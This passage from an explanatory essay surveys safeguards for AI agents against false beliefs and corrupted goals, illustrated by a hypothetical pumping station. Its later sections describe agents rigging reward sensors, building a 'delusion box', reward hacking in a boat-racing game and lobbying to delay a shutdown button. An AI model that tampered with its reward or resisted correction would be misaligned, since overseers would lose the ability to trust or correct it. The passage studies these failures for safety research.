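Copperhollow's agents also have a perception gate, which limits how much they take in and favours what is new. Marsden and colleagues removed it in three runs of a week each. The average belief store grew from 817 entries to 44,021, and the number of acts the ledger accepted fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per run. The agents formed no beliefs about their own work, compared with 12 to 18 per run with the gate. They also drew less water, which changed even the public record of the settlement's supply.

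A mass of observations, most of them presumably accurate but useless, overwhelmed these agents, although nobody had told them anything false. A gate on beliefs can therefore be worth having even without deception. However, the researchers removed several mechanisms at once, so they can't say which of them mattered.

### Preventing a false belief and containing it

Safeguards can work by *prevention*, which keeps a false proposition from becoming a belief, or by *containment*, which lets the agent hold the belief but stops acts based on it from taking effect. In the testimony experiment, distrust prevented the false belief and the ledger contained it. The ledger kept the imaginary lot out of the settlement's history every time, but the agents that believed in the lot stayed wrong all week and wasted hundreds of acts, which only prevention avoided.

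At the pumping station, containment could be an interlock, a device that blocks any command to switch off pump A unless it measures current in pump B's motor. The agent still believes the false note, but its command fails and the district stays dry. The technician still can't fit the bearing, and the agent may keep trying to switch off pump A. The belief also remains in the agent's memory, where it can affect anything the interlock doesn't control, such as the date of B's next inspection or a message to the scheduling agent.

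Containment is attractive because it doesn't depend on where the false belief came from. The ledger stopped acts based on the agents' own bad hypotheses as well as those based on planted testimony. A trust score for outside sources would not have addressed the hypotheses.

It was also unusually easy in Copperhollow. The program that guards the ledger has direct access to the true state of the world, whereas the interlock has only a sensor, which can stick. Every act based on the falsehood was also impossible, because the lot didn't exist. Switching off pump A while B is off is possible, so a check that an act is possible would allow it. In the tribunal experiments, Copperhollow's ledger recorded the saboteurs' cuts because the cuts, though harmful, were real.

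Marsden and colleagues anticipate the objection that they built a ledger to refuse invalid acts and then found that it refused them. They answer that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and it is still worth testing whether they do under load. That seems right for the refusals, which were tested by thousands of attempts, but not for everything the paper lists as having held. The ledger is also meant to reject false claims that a duty is done, but all 2,581 of the language model's claims to have done a duty were true, so the experiment didn't test this protection.

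Agents without a ledger keep a false belief unless something corrects it. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent spread invented claims among five others, which could also publish articles for each other to find. Silencing the source halfway through barely changed acceptance of the claims. Acceptance was 84.4% with no countermeasure, 79.7% with a reminder to think independently in force from the start, and 27.8% when every agent received a correction after the claim had spread. The reminder's small effect is weak evidence against prevention, because it only asked the agents to be careful and kept nothing out of their memories, whereas the distrusting inhabitants of Copperhollow had a gate that rejected the claim outright.

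The largest gap in the evidence for containment concerns agents that want to get past it. Copperhollow is a single designed world, and the testimony experiment had only three runs per condition. Its agents were deceived, overloaded or restarted, but never rewarded for evading the ledger, and the believers made the same kind of attempt hundreds of times. Marsden and colleagues state that they did not test an agent that searches for a route the ledger doesn't cover, so their 5,455 refusals are not evidence of how long such an agent would take to find one.

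## Truth maintenance and BeliefBank: checking that all beliefs are consistent

Copperhollow's inhabitants spent a week trying to work with an imaginary lot of goods because their software never compared their belief in the lot with the hundreds of refusals they received. A consistency check makes that comparison, so it can sometimes catch a falsehood that came from a trusted source. Programs that do this are decades older than language-model agents, and researchers had already found the main difficulties in the 1970s and 1980s.

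### Recording the reasons for a belief

In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described an influential early design that he called a truth maintenance system. It runs alongside a reasoning program and stores each conclusion the program draws, together with its *justification*, the beliefs it followed from. The system only keeps track of reasons and cannot check whether beliefs are true, and Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name.

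*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that in Doyle's system every belief is either "in", meaning that the agent currently holds it, or "out". A justification can require some beliefs to be in and others to be out. Requiring a belief to be out lets the agent reason by default, for example that pump B is running unless there is a fault report. When two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces their justifications back to the underlying assumptions. It picks one assumption to reject and brings in a belief that the assumption required to be out. The assumption then goes out, along with every conclusion that has no other support. An agent that gives up "B is running" would therefore also drop its conclusion that B's next inspection can wait.

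Doyle's system holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which de Kleer thought too restrictive. If two assumptions contradict each other, the system works with one or the other and cannot easily compare the resulting sets of beliefs. But the contradiction only rules out conclusions that depend on both assumptions. De Kleer's design therefore lets contradictory beliefs stay in the store and labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

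Suppose the maintenance agent makes three assumptions: that the note in the log is correct (N), that running pumps draw power (R), and that the meter on B's motor works (M). The meter reads zero. The labels then look like this:

| Statement | Where the agent gets it | Holds under |
|---|---|---|
| B is running | the note | {N} |
| A can be switched off | "B is running" | {N} |
| B's next inspection can wait | "B is running" | {N} |
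| B is drawing power | "B is running" and the rule about pumps | {N, R} |
| B is drawing no power | the meter | {M} |

The last two statements cannot both be true, so the system records {N, R, M} as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that cannot all hold. It then rejects any line of reasoning that uses all three. If the agent gives up N, the labels show at once that the first four statements have lost their support. If a technician also confirms in a signed report that B is running, the label on "B is running" gains a second set of assumptions, and the statement still has support without the note.

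A designer could use these labels to enforce a cautious rule that lets the agent switch off A only if doing so is safe under every largest set of assumptions that remains possible. Here the possible sets are {N, R}, {N, M} and {R, M}. Because {R, M} doesn't support switching off A, the agent waits. But anyone who can write in the log can delay the work by planting a contradiction.

The nogood does not show which assumption is false. The note may be wrong, the meter may be broken, or (much less plausibly) B may be running without power. Earlier programs for finding faults in electronic circuits, which de Kleer cites as one origin of his design, had the same problem. They predicted what the circuit should do if every component worked, and treated a contradiction as evidence that at least one of the components the prediction depended on had failed. The best next measurement was the one that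 would reveal the most about the assumptions still in doubt.

At the station, that might mean checking the flow gauge on B's outlet. If the gauge shows no water, the note conflicts with both the gauge and the meter. Giving up the note resolves both contradictions, whereas keeping it means supposing that two instruments failed at once. If water is flowing, suspicion shifts to the meter.

This process starts only when beliefs contradict each other. Suppose the meter has stuck at yesterday's normal reading, or a saboteur has altered it to match the note. Then N, R and M are consistent, the system records no nogood, and the agent has no reason to look at the flow gauge. Pump A stops while B is off, even though the consistency check worked as designed.

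### Which belief to give up

Logicians have studied in general terms how to choose between conflicting beliefs. In *On the Logic of Theory Change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) developed what became the standard treatment, usually called AGM after their initials. Its guiding idea is minimal change, which means that a reasoner who has to give up beliefs should give up no more than necessary.

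To remove a statement p from a set of beliefs K, the reasoner first finds the largest subsets of K that no longer imply p. These form the collection K ⊥ p. A selection function γ picks the best of them, and the reasoner keeps whatever the chosen subsets have in common:

K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p).

To accept a new statement that conflicts with K, the reasoner removes the statement's negation and then adds the statement itself:

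K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Take an agent that believes B is running and that running pumps draw power, and then learns that B is drawing no power. It has to remove "B is drawing power", which follows from its two beliefs together. One largest subset keeps the claim about B and drops the rule about pumps, while the other does the reverse. Each gives up a single belief, so minimal change leaves a tie. If γ picks both subsets, the agent keeps neither belief on this short list, and a doubtful note has cost it a piece of elementary engineering. (The full theory also counts everything that follows from the beliefs, so slightly more survives.)

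Another problem for an agent that may be under attack is that AGM revision always accepts the newest statement. If the agent reads the meter and then the note, it must keep the note and give up either the meter reading or the rule. This makes sense when the latest information is also the best, but it would let an attacker make the agent accept a false statement by writing it last.

Something other than logic therefore has to break ties. Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) credit this point to Gärdenfors in *The role of goals in belief selection*, and propose using the agent's goals. In their example, a politician believes that a liberal policy reduces unemployment, that higher government spending does too, and that lower unemployment will get him re-elected. Someone he trusts then convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected. He now has to give up either his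 belief that the policy reduces unemployment or his belief that lower unemployment will get him re-elected.

Boella and colleagues say he should give up the first. He can then still raise spending and hope to win. If lower unemployment turns out not to win elections, he has tried in vain, but he would have lost anyway. They distinguish this from wishful thinking, which would mean keeping a belief because he wants it to be true.

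The argument works because the politician loses nothing important by trying and failing, but at the station, acting on a false belief can flood a district. If the agent's only goal is to get the bearing fitted, this method of breaking ties favours believing the note, which lets the work go ahead. If the agent also has the goal of keeping the district dry, the method favours believing that B is off. The agent will then send B a start command before touching A, which does no harm if B was already running. So the method can lead to sensible caution, but it also lets a corrupted goal corrupt the agent's beliefs.

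### The cost of checking everything

The computation needed to check whether all of an agent's beliefs can be true together grows very quickly with the number of beliefs. The simplest method is to list every combination of true and false in a truth table and look for one that satisfies all the beliefs. With n logically independent propositions, the table has 2ⁿ lines.

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculated how large a truth table a computer at the limits of physics could check. He assumed it could check one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, which gives about 2.9 × 10²³ lines per second. Over 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines, too few to finish a table for 138 propositions, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Doubling its speed would let it handle just one more proposition. Cherniak put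 the contents of a human mind very roughly at three million items. Even the simple inhabitants of Copperhollow held several hundred beliefs on average.

Cherniak aimed this argument at philosophers who treated perfect consistency as a condition of having beliefs, and it works against them. It is weaker evidence about what software can do, because a truth table is about the slowest way to test consistency. In one of de Kleer's small puzzles, trying every combination takes 24 time-consuming computations. A program that backtracks as soon as it hits a contradiction needs 14, and 8 of those are easy to avoid, mostly by recording what each result depended on. Modern solvers handle many practical problems with thousands of propositions, and for beliefs that consist only of simple if-then rules, the time needed grows roughly in proportion to the rules' total length.

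But no known method for checking consistency is fast in every case. De Kleer's labels can also become unmanageably large, since n assumptions allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. And if the beliefs use full first-order logic, Church's theorem rules out any general procedure that can always determine whether they are consistent.

People and machines manage without fully consistent beliefs. It is more realistic to picture an agent's beliefs as a web in which each belief fits the ones near it, while distant parts may contradict each other without the agent noticing. Only a reasoner with unlimited time could reach the ideal of consistency across the whole web. This is awkward for theories that describe an agent by a single probability distribution, because such a distribution cannot represent the contradictions in real agents' beliefs.

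Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, defends a version of this picture for the human mind. People cannot check a revised belief against everything else they know, and the hard part is deciding where to stop looking. Stephens argues that separate mental modules, each with access to limited information, make the task manageable but leave some false beliefs practically impossible to revise and some contradictions permanently unresolved. He thinks certain delusions arise this way, from a system that works as designed and sacrifices accuracy for speed.

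The station agent could make the same trade-off. Its maintenance file might contain "pump B is running", and its electrical file "breaker 7 has tripped". Each file is consistent on its own, so checking them separately would not reveal the contradiction between them. The agent can find it only by combining both entries with the fact that breaker 7 feeds pump B.

One practical compromise is to check only the beliefs relevant to the action. Before switching off A, the agent can look up the belief it relies on to judge the command safe, then compare it with everything it has on pump B's motor, power supply and outlet. This small set covers the contradictions most likely to matter for this command, but the check still requires somebody to have recorded which breaker feeds which pump.

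### BeliefBank: a solver for a language model's answers

Truth maintenance requires a list of beliefs with clear logical connections. A language model has no such list built in, and its answers to different questions can contradict each other. BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues presented in 2021, added a list by storing the model's answers to yes-or-no questions as beliefs, each weighted by the model's confidence. It also included constraints, such as the rule that nothing can be both a bird and a fish.

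BeliefBank had two ways to improve the stored answers. The first was a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for the least costly way to satisfy as many conditions as possible. In effect, it chose truth values to minimise

(total weight of the beliefs it flips) + (total weight of the constraints it breaks).

If the model had answered with high confidence that a swallow is a bird and with low confidence that it is a fish, the solver would flip the second answer. The other way was feedback, in which BeliefBank added relevant stored beliefs to the prompt for another question so that the model would take them into account.

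In a controlled test with facts about plants and animals, the combined system became more accurate as well as more consistent. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an agent can be consistently wrong. Accuracy probably improved because the model was right about most of these everyday facts and its errors were scattered, so the correct answers could outweigh the wrong ones. The test also used constraints that were more carefully prepared than any a maintenance agent would have when reading an unfamiliar log.

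Kassner and colleagues removed part of that limitation in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023). The language model itself generated the statements supporting an answer and the links between them, and a solver then removed contradictions from the resulting graph. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, while they claimed only that overall accuracy did not suffer. This helps anyone who wants to follow a model's reasons, but it is weaker evidence that removing contradictions makes a model's beliefs more accurate.

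More recent agents store claims from documents, tools and other agents, so it is less safe to assume that their errors are scattered. Li and colleagues tested shared memories and found that the model almost always repeated a stored falsehood if nothing else in the memory contradicted it.

### Belief filtering

*Belief Filtering for Epistemic Control in Linguistic State Space* (Dumbrava, 2025) proposes putting checks throughout an agent's reasoning. The agent stores everything it believes, intends or remembers as short sentences. The store is divided by function, such as perception, planning or memory, and by how abstract the sentences are. Filters screen sentences by content, using a whitelist that admits only approved kinds or a blacklist that excludes forbidden ones. Because the store is divided, a strict filter on plans need not interfere with what the agent perceives.

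The filters can act when the agent takes in new information, retrieves a memory, reflects on its own beliefs or makes a plan. A claim from an unverified source might go into a separate low-trust store until the agent can confirm it. If the agent recalls the access code for a door but also believes the door is permanently sealed, a filter can hold back the code. Dumbrava suggests building the filters from written rules, trained classifiers or formal maps of concepts, possibly in combination.

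One of the examples closely resembles the pumping station. An agent believes that its main server is online, then receives an alert that it is offline. The filter detects the conflict and sensibly flags it for further diagnosis, but it may also quarantine the alert or lower its confidence score. In the pumping station, quarantine would set aside the meter's zero reading and leave the belief "B is running" unchanged.

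The two statements about the server may not contradict each other, since a server can be online at eight and offline at ten. If the store records the time of each statement, the alert is new information and the agent should update its belief. If it doesn't, the filter will flag a contradiction whenever something changes, and a preference for existing beliefs will make the agent slow to notice the changes it most needs to know about.

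Dumbrava did not test the design and leaves empirical evaluation to future work. The paper's "Observed Implications" section reports no experiment. Dumbrava acknowledges some likely problems: an agent might learn to phrase a forbidden thought so that it passes the filter, ordinary language is often ambiguous, and filters that are too strict could make the agent rigid. The proposal is best read as identifying places where a designer could put a check. No evidence yet shows how many corrupted beliefs such filters would stop, or how many true beliefs they would also block.

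### When the check protects the error

The server example illustrates the main objection to consistency checks. When a check finds a contradiction, it removes whichever belief has less support. If the false belief has more support, the check removes the true one, leaving the agent's beliefs more consistent but less accurate.

BeliefBank's method shows how this happens. Suppose the agent gives the note a weight of 0.9, because it is a clear statement, and the meter reading a weight of 0.6. The rule that running pumps draw power has a weight of 5, so the solver will not break it. Then two more entries arrive. The first is a true reading of zero from the flow gauge, which has a weight of 0.5 and comes with a rule, also weighted 5, that running pumps move water. The second is a message from the scheduling agent saying that B is running, which has a weight of 0.4.

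| Entries in memory | Cost of rejecting the claim that B runs | Cost of rejecting the readings | What the solver keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note and meter | 0.9 | 0.6 | the claim |
| Note, meter and flow gauge | 0.9 | 1.1 | the readings |
| The same, plus the scheduling agent's message | 1.3 | 1.1 | the claim |

In the first row, the solver rejects a true reading because the false note has more weight. Adding the flow gauge's reading corrects this. The scheduling agent's message then reverses the correction, although that agent knows about pump B only because the maintenance agent told it. The solver has therefore counted one unsigned note twice and rejected two working instruments. If the agent infers that both instruments are broken, it may also ignore their next readings, which it needs to check the pump. Feedback like BeliefBank's could make this worse, because a model that reads "B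 is running" in its prompt may be more likely to agree that the meter is faulty.

Better source weights help with this. If the agent records that the message came from its own note, it can count the two entries once, and the readings outweigh them by 1.1 to 0.9. If it also gives unsigned notes a weight of 0.3, the meter alone is enough. Truth maintenance already stores the reasons for each belief, so an agent that keeps these records across messages has the information it needs to find the duplicate.

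Even a source that deserves a high weight can be wrong, like the station's own sensor when it sticks, or Dave in the murder case. Weights therefore have to stay moderate. If the agent had given the note a weight of 10, it would have needed more than twenty independent readings, weighted 0.5 each, to outweigh it. If no evidence could exceed the note's weight, the belief would be permanent.

Fresh observation is the stronger response because it adds information from outside the agent's existing beliefs. It works only if the new measurement could differ from the old one. Reading a stuck meter ten times produces ten matching entries and no new information, but a technician who inspects pump B can find that it is off even if every record in the system lists it as on.

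An agent that measures only when it notices a contradiction will still miss cases where the log and the meter are both wrong but agree. To catch these, the station needs a standing rule that someone or something independent of both must confirm that B is running before A goes off, however consistent the records look. Each check requires a short walk or a second sensor, and on most days it will confirm what the agent already believed.

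## Checking goals, and learning them from a corrupted signal

An agent that has confirmed every fact about pump B can still flood the district if it pursues the wrong goal, or two sensible goals that conflict. How a goal check can help depends on how the agent got its goals. Some agents hold their goals as written statements, which a program can compare with each other and with the designers' instructions. Others learn their goals from a reward signal, which can be false, like the note in the log.

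### Conflicts between written goals

Belief-desire-intention agents often pursue several goals at once, and their software may not detect when one undoes another. In *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* (2011), Winikoff called agent platforms "surprisingly naive" in how they handle such conflicts. Part of the difficulty is how programmers write goals. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues distinguish a description of the state the agent seeks from the set of plans for reaching it. An agent that stores only the plans can carry them out, but it has no description of the intended state to check against its other goals.

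Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, gave agents a way to detect when pursuing one goal destroys a condition that another goal still depends on. Each plan includes a list of what must be true before it starts, what must stay true while it runs, and what it changes. The agent uses these lists to build a summary for each goal. The summary separates definite effects, which occur whichever plan the agent picks, from potential effects, which occur with only some plans.

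Suppose the maintenance agent has a standing goal of saving electricity when the water is low, and can do so either by slowing pump B or by switching it off. It also has the job of getting pump A's bearing fitted:

| Goal | Needed at the start | Needed throughout | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit A's bearing | B is running | B is running | A is off until the job ends (definite) |
| Save electricity | the water is low | nothing | B is slow, or B is off (both potential) |

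An agent that tests each goal separately finds nothing wrong. B is running, so the agent switches A off. An hour later the water is low, so the agent switches B off too, and the district has no running pump while the technician is still working on the bearing.

With the summaries, the agent protects the condition "B is running" until A is back in service. Before each step, it compares the step's effects with the conditions it is protecting. Switching B off would violate "B is running", so the agent has to wait or slow B down instead. If switching B off were the only way to save electricity, "B is off" would be a definite effect, and the agent would know before it started that it could not pursue the two goals at the same time, only one after the other.

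The summaries can grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans, so the method takes a lot of computation for a busy agent. It also needs complete declarations. If the programmer forgot to list "B is off" among the effects of the electricity plan, the agent finds no conflict. The method also protects bad goals in the same way as good ones. If a saboteur plants the goal of keeping both pumps off, the agent may postpone the operator's order to start B because the order interferes with a goal it is already pursuing.

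### Dropping a goal that nobody approved

To catch the saboteur's goal, the agent has to compare it with something outside its own list. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, proposes a rule for this, for agents that run on formal logic and inspect their own state as they work. An agent that keeps learning may form goals that nobody gave it, so testing it before release is not enough. Each of Costantini's rules names a condition to monitor, how often to check it, and a reaction if the check fails. The rule for goals amounts to this:

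```
NEVER  goal(G) and (not designer_specified(G)
                    or not user_approved(G))
otherwise  drop(G)
```

(The published rule begins with ALWAYS. Under the paper's own definition the reaction runs when the monitored condition fails, so that version would drop the wrong goals. NEVER gives the behaviour that the text describes.)

At the station, a planted instruction to stop both pumps would become a goal that neither the designers nor the operator had asked for, and the agent would drop it. But the agent may also decide for itself to start pump B before it takes A out of service. Nobody listed that goal either, and dropping it would be a false alarm. To separate these cases, Costantini's rule relies entirely on two tests that the programmer has to write, `designer_specified` and `user_approved`. These tests must decide whether a goal fits somebody's intention, which is the hard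 part of a goal check. Some combined designs replace the yes-or-no answer with a running score of fit with the user's intent.

Another weakness is that the agent checks its rules only at intervals, for example every ten minutes in Costantini's rule for keeping an office warm. Switching off a pump takes seconds, so the agent could do it between checks. Costantini acknowledges that an agent may briefly break a resource limit between checks, and suggests checking more often or leaving a safety margin. A margin works for a quantity such as water or battery charge, but not for a forbidden goal, which an agent either has or doesn't have. It would be safer to run the test whenever the agent is about to adopt a goal, as Nowaczyk's adoption filter does.

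Costantini's experiments measured speed, not how many bad goals the rule would catch. An agent that kept a queue free of duplicates ran faster with the new rules than with ordinary logic programming once the queue was long.

### The delusion box

There is little for either check to examine when an agent learns its goal from reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number after each step and learns to maximize the total. That number is the agent's only information about what its designers intended.

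Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to rewrite anything that comes in, including the reward. They asked what four kinds of highly capable agent would do with it. An agent that maximises reward sets the box to deliver the maximum, then acts on the world only to keep itself and the box running. An agent that seeks a goal defined by what it observes can have the box display success. An agent that seeks to predict its observations can make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no use for the box, because the box can return nothing that the agent didn't put in. This result is of little help to the station's designers, because an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to do repairs such as fitting a bearing.

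This behaviour is commonly called *wireheading*. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an earlier remedy by Hibbard, which is to define the agent's goal over states of the world instead of over its inputs. A chess agent of this kind values winning positions on the board, so it gains nothing from a sensor that falsely reports a win. However, the designers must specify the value of every state in terms of the agent's internal representation. This is feasible for chess but much harder for a vague aim such as making people happy, or for a neural network whose internal states its designers cannot read.

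### True and observed reward

An agent can go wrong in this way without being clever enough to build a delusion box. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that scored points by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The paper models badly chosen scores, broken sensors and deliberate tampering as one problem.

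In the model, the agent's actions move it between states. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want, and a corruption function C_s, which turns it into the observed reward

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

The agent sees only R̂(s). Where the channel works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged, but in the lagoon it turns a true reward of 0 into a high score. Ordinary noise averages out over repeated visits, but the lagoon gives the same false score every time.

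Everitt and colleagues measure the damage by *regret*, the true reward that an agent loses compared with the best agent that knows which world it is in:

regret after t steps = (total true reward of the best informed agent) − (total true reward of this agent).

If the agent could be in any of several worlds, they count the worst case.

At the pumping station, suppose the score counts silent alarms, and the agent can settle in one of two states. In the first it has repaired pump B, and the alarms work and occasionally ring. In the second it has cut the alarm line. The same observations fit two worlds:

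| State | Observed reward | True reward if the designers want working pumps | True reward if they want silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B repaired | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Alarm line cut | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Since the agent sees the same numbers in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, an agent that cuts the line has a regret of 80 in the first world and 0 in the second, while an agent that keeps B repaired has a regret of 0 in the first and 80 in the second. An agent that spends half its time in each state has a regret of 40 in either world, and no strategy has a lower worst-case regret.

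The paper's *no-free-lunch theorem* generalises this. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, as in the table, where the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) but the corruption makes the observed reward the same. An agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

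A person would immediately dismiss the mirror world because people know what alarms are for. The agent has only the score, so it needs knowledge from another source to rule that world out.

An agent can still perform badly even if it knows that some rewards may be false. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that uses it only as evidence about the true reward. They limit how many states can be corrupt, let the agent move around freely, and make high true rewards common, but still construct cases in which both agents do almost as badly as possible. With ten states open to corruption, each agent's worst-case regret approaches 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. The second agent works out which observed value is the best sign of a high true reward, then settles in a state that shows this value. If that state is the corrupt one, the agent can't detect the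 mistake from anything it observes.

### Several views of each state

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If cutting the alarm line also corrupts the score, the agent can get no evidence elsewhere that the score is wrong. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive an evaluation of another. For instance, while the agent is in the workshop, the operator could tell it what she thinks of cutting the alarm line.

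They prove that an agent can then learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time, under three main conditions:

- Some states may be guaranteed safe. Of the rest, at most q are corrupt, and an agent in any state that isn't corrupt receives only correct evaluations, though it may receive none for some states.
- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time.
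- For each state, the agent can observe the reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states.

The number 2q comes from a majority vote. Among 2q + 1 views, at most q are false, and the remaining q + 1 or more all agree because they are true. In the smallest interesting case, q = 1, the agent needs three views:

| Where the agent is | Evaluation of "B repaired" | Evaluation of "alarm line cut" |
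|---|---|---|
| B repaired | 1 | 0 |
| Alarm line cut | 0 | 1 |
| Workshop | 1 | 0 |

Two of the three rows agree in each column, so the agent correctly learns that repairing B is good and cutting the line is bad. With only the first two rows, it would face a tie, since either state could be the corrupt one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would see only its score for the repaired pump in one state and its score for the cut line in the other. If both scores were 1 and at most one was false, both states could be good, or either one could be bad.

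The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the agent gets the same pair of evaluations from two states. If at most one of these states is corrupt, the evaluations must be the true rewards, because any other pair of true rewards would require both states to be corrupt. When evaluations may disagree, the agent needs them from three states to guarantee an answer.

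The theorem's guarantee depends on q being right. Suppose the evaluations in the workshop arrive over the same faulty cable as those at the cut alarm line, so that both places report 0 and 1. Two states are now corrupt, so the theorem requires five views. An agent that still assumes q = 1 takes the majority and concludes that its designers want the line cut. The theorem doesn't require the views to be statistically independent, only that no more than q of the states are corrupt. Using separate cables and separate observers makes a small q believable. The scheduling agent did the same kind of damage when it repeated the false note, because it added a vote without adding any evidence.

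A finite expected time can also be very long. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has collected every view, which takes at most

4D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

steps on average. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. With 20 states, 10 actions and D = 5, the limit is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ steps. A better explorer would need far fewer, so the figure says little about practical speed. The more serious problem for a pumping station is that an agent wandering at random sooner or later tries having both pumps off in a storm. The condition that it can always get back to any other state assumes that no damage is permanent. Decoupled feedback does at least make safer exploration possible, because the operator can give her opinion of a flood without the agent having to cause one.

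One view of each state is enough, without a vote, if it comes from a safe state, such as a laboratory where the operator evaluates the agent's work and the designers have verified the channel. Everitt and colleagues consider this realistic for careful human evaluations. They are also hopeful about agents that learn values from stories, which can describe any state from anywhere.

They are less optimistic about agents that learn by watching a person act, because a person's actions mostly show how she ranks the states within her reach. In one of their examples, whenever the agent is in state 2, it sees the person choose to stay there, yet half the time she ends up in state 1. The agent would observe the same thing whether she wants to stay and is often carried away, or its perception is faulty in state 2 and she is trying to leave, succeeding half the time. An agent that considers faulty perception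 less likely will stay in state 2 permanently, even if she wants to leave.

When an agent cannot get more views, it can still avoid chasing the highest score. A *quantilising* agent explores every state, picks one at random from all those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If at most q of the |S| states are corrupt and high rewards are common enough, Everitt and colleagues show that its average regret per step, with the best threshold, is at most

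1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

With one corrupt state among 100, the threshold is 0.9 and the limit is 0.19, a large improvement on agents that may lose nearly everything. But the limit applies only to the average loss. The guarantee allows for as few as ten states above the threshold, in which case the agent has a one in ten chance of picking the corrupt state and never leaving it. That risk may be acceptable in a boat race, but not at a station that keeps a district dry.

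### Barring actions that bias the evidence

A year earlier, Everitt and Hutter kept a single reward signal and restricted what the agent may do to it. Their agent treats reward as evidence about its designers' goal, rather than valuing it for its own sake. It starts with several hypotheses about that goal, each a utility function u that assigns a value to every state. This creates a new reason for wireheading, even though it seems to remove the original one. The agent can tamper with the evidence so that it points to a goal that is easier to achieve.

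They work through this for a chess agent. With probability 2/3 its designers want it to win (u₁), and with probability 1/3 they want it to lose (u₂). It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 on both hypotheses, or lose on purpose, which is worth −1 under u₁ and 1 under u₂. By its present beliefs, losing is worth

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

so it should prefer the neutral position. But now suppose it can also fix its reward sensor at 1. It predicts that after losing it will read a 1, and since only u₂ gives a 1 for a loss, it will then be certain that u₂ is correct. By those later beliefs, losing is worth 1. So if nothing restrains it, the agent loses the game and rigs the sensor.

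The restraint compares two forecasts of the reward r that the agent will read in state s. One forecast, B(r | s), is its honest expectation of what the sensor will show, including the effect of any tampering. The other, C(r | s), is what its beliefs about the goal imply that a working sensor would show. An action is *consistency-preserving* if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the agent thinks the action could lead to. Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test, because B gives a reading of 1 a probability of 1 and C gives it only 1/3. Losing with a working sensor passes.

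If an action passes, the agent cannot expect in advance that taking it will shift its beliefs about the goal in any particular direction. It can still learn from the result. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk: deciding to look should not change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk, but seeing it should. If the agent chooses only among consistency-preserving actions, the value of an action a simplifies to

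V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

summed over all states s and utility functions u. The reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing the reading. In the chess example it compares 0 with −1/3 and leaves the sensor alone.

That simplification follows from the definition, but the agent is useful only under several further assumptions. The two forecasts must agree whenever the sensor works, or the rule will forbid honest actions too. At least one action must pass the test. To conclude that the agent learns the right goal, Everitt and Hutter also assume that the sensor goes wrong only if the agent deliberately interferes with it. Their proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they left longer sequences to future work.

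The assumption about deliberate interference is the one most likely to fail at a pumping station, where a sensor can stick or a saboteur can rewire it without the agent's help. The rule removes an incentive and doesn't detect faults. In the neutral chess position, both hypotheses predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. (Everitt and Hutter say that a sensor stuck at 0 would also pass after a loss. It would not under their definition, because neither hypothesis predicts a 0 there.)

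Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a simulation with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor conditions. A reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor falsely showed the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor. To make the two forecasts agree, Everitt and Hutter first had to give the agent two states where they knew the sensor worked. So this method, like the laboratory in the later paper, requires someone who can vouch for a few observations.

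### Coherent goals that do harm

An agent can pass a goal check and still do damage. If the designers in the chess example reverse the probabilities by mistake, giving u₂ a probability of 2/3, losing on purpose is worth 1/3. The agent then loses deliberately, even though the sensor works and the action is consistency-preserving. Over many games, accurate rewards would correct the mistake after the first loss. If the designers had left the true goal off the list, however, no reward could correct the agent, because evidence cannot raise a probability of zero.

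In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulates a subtler failure in an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol-car production, and −2 afterwards. Electric cars always earn 1. People press the button after six steps unless the agent influences them. It can build nine petrol cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a delay.

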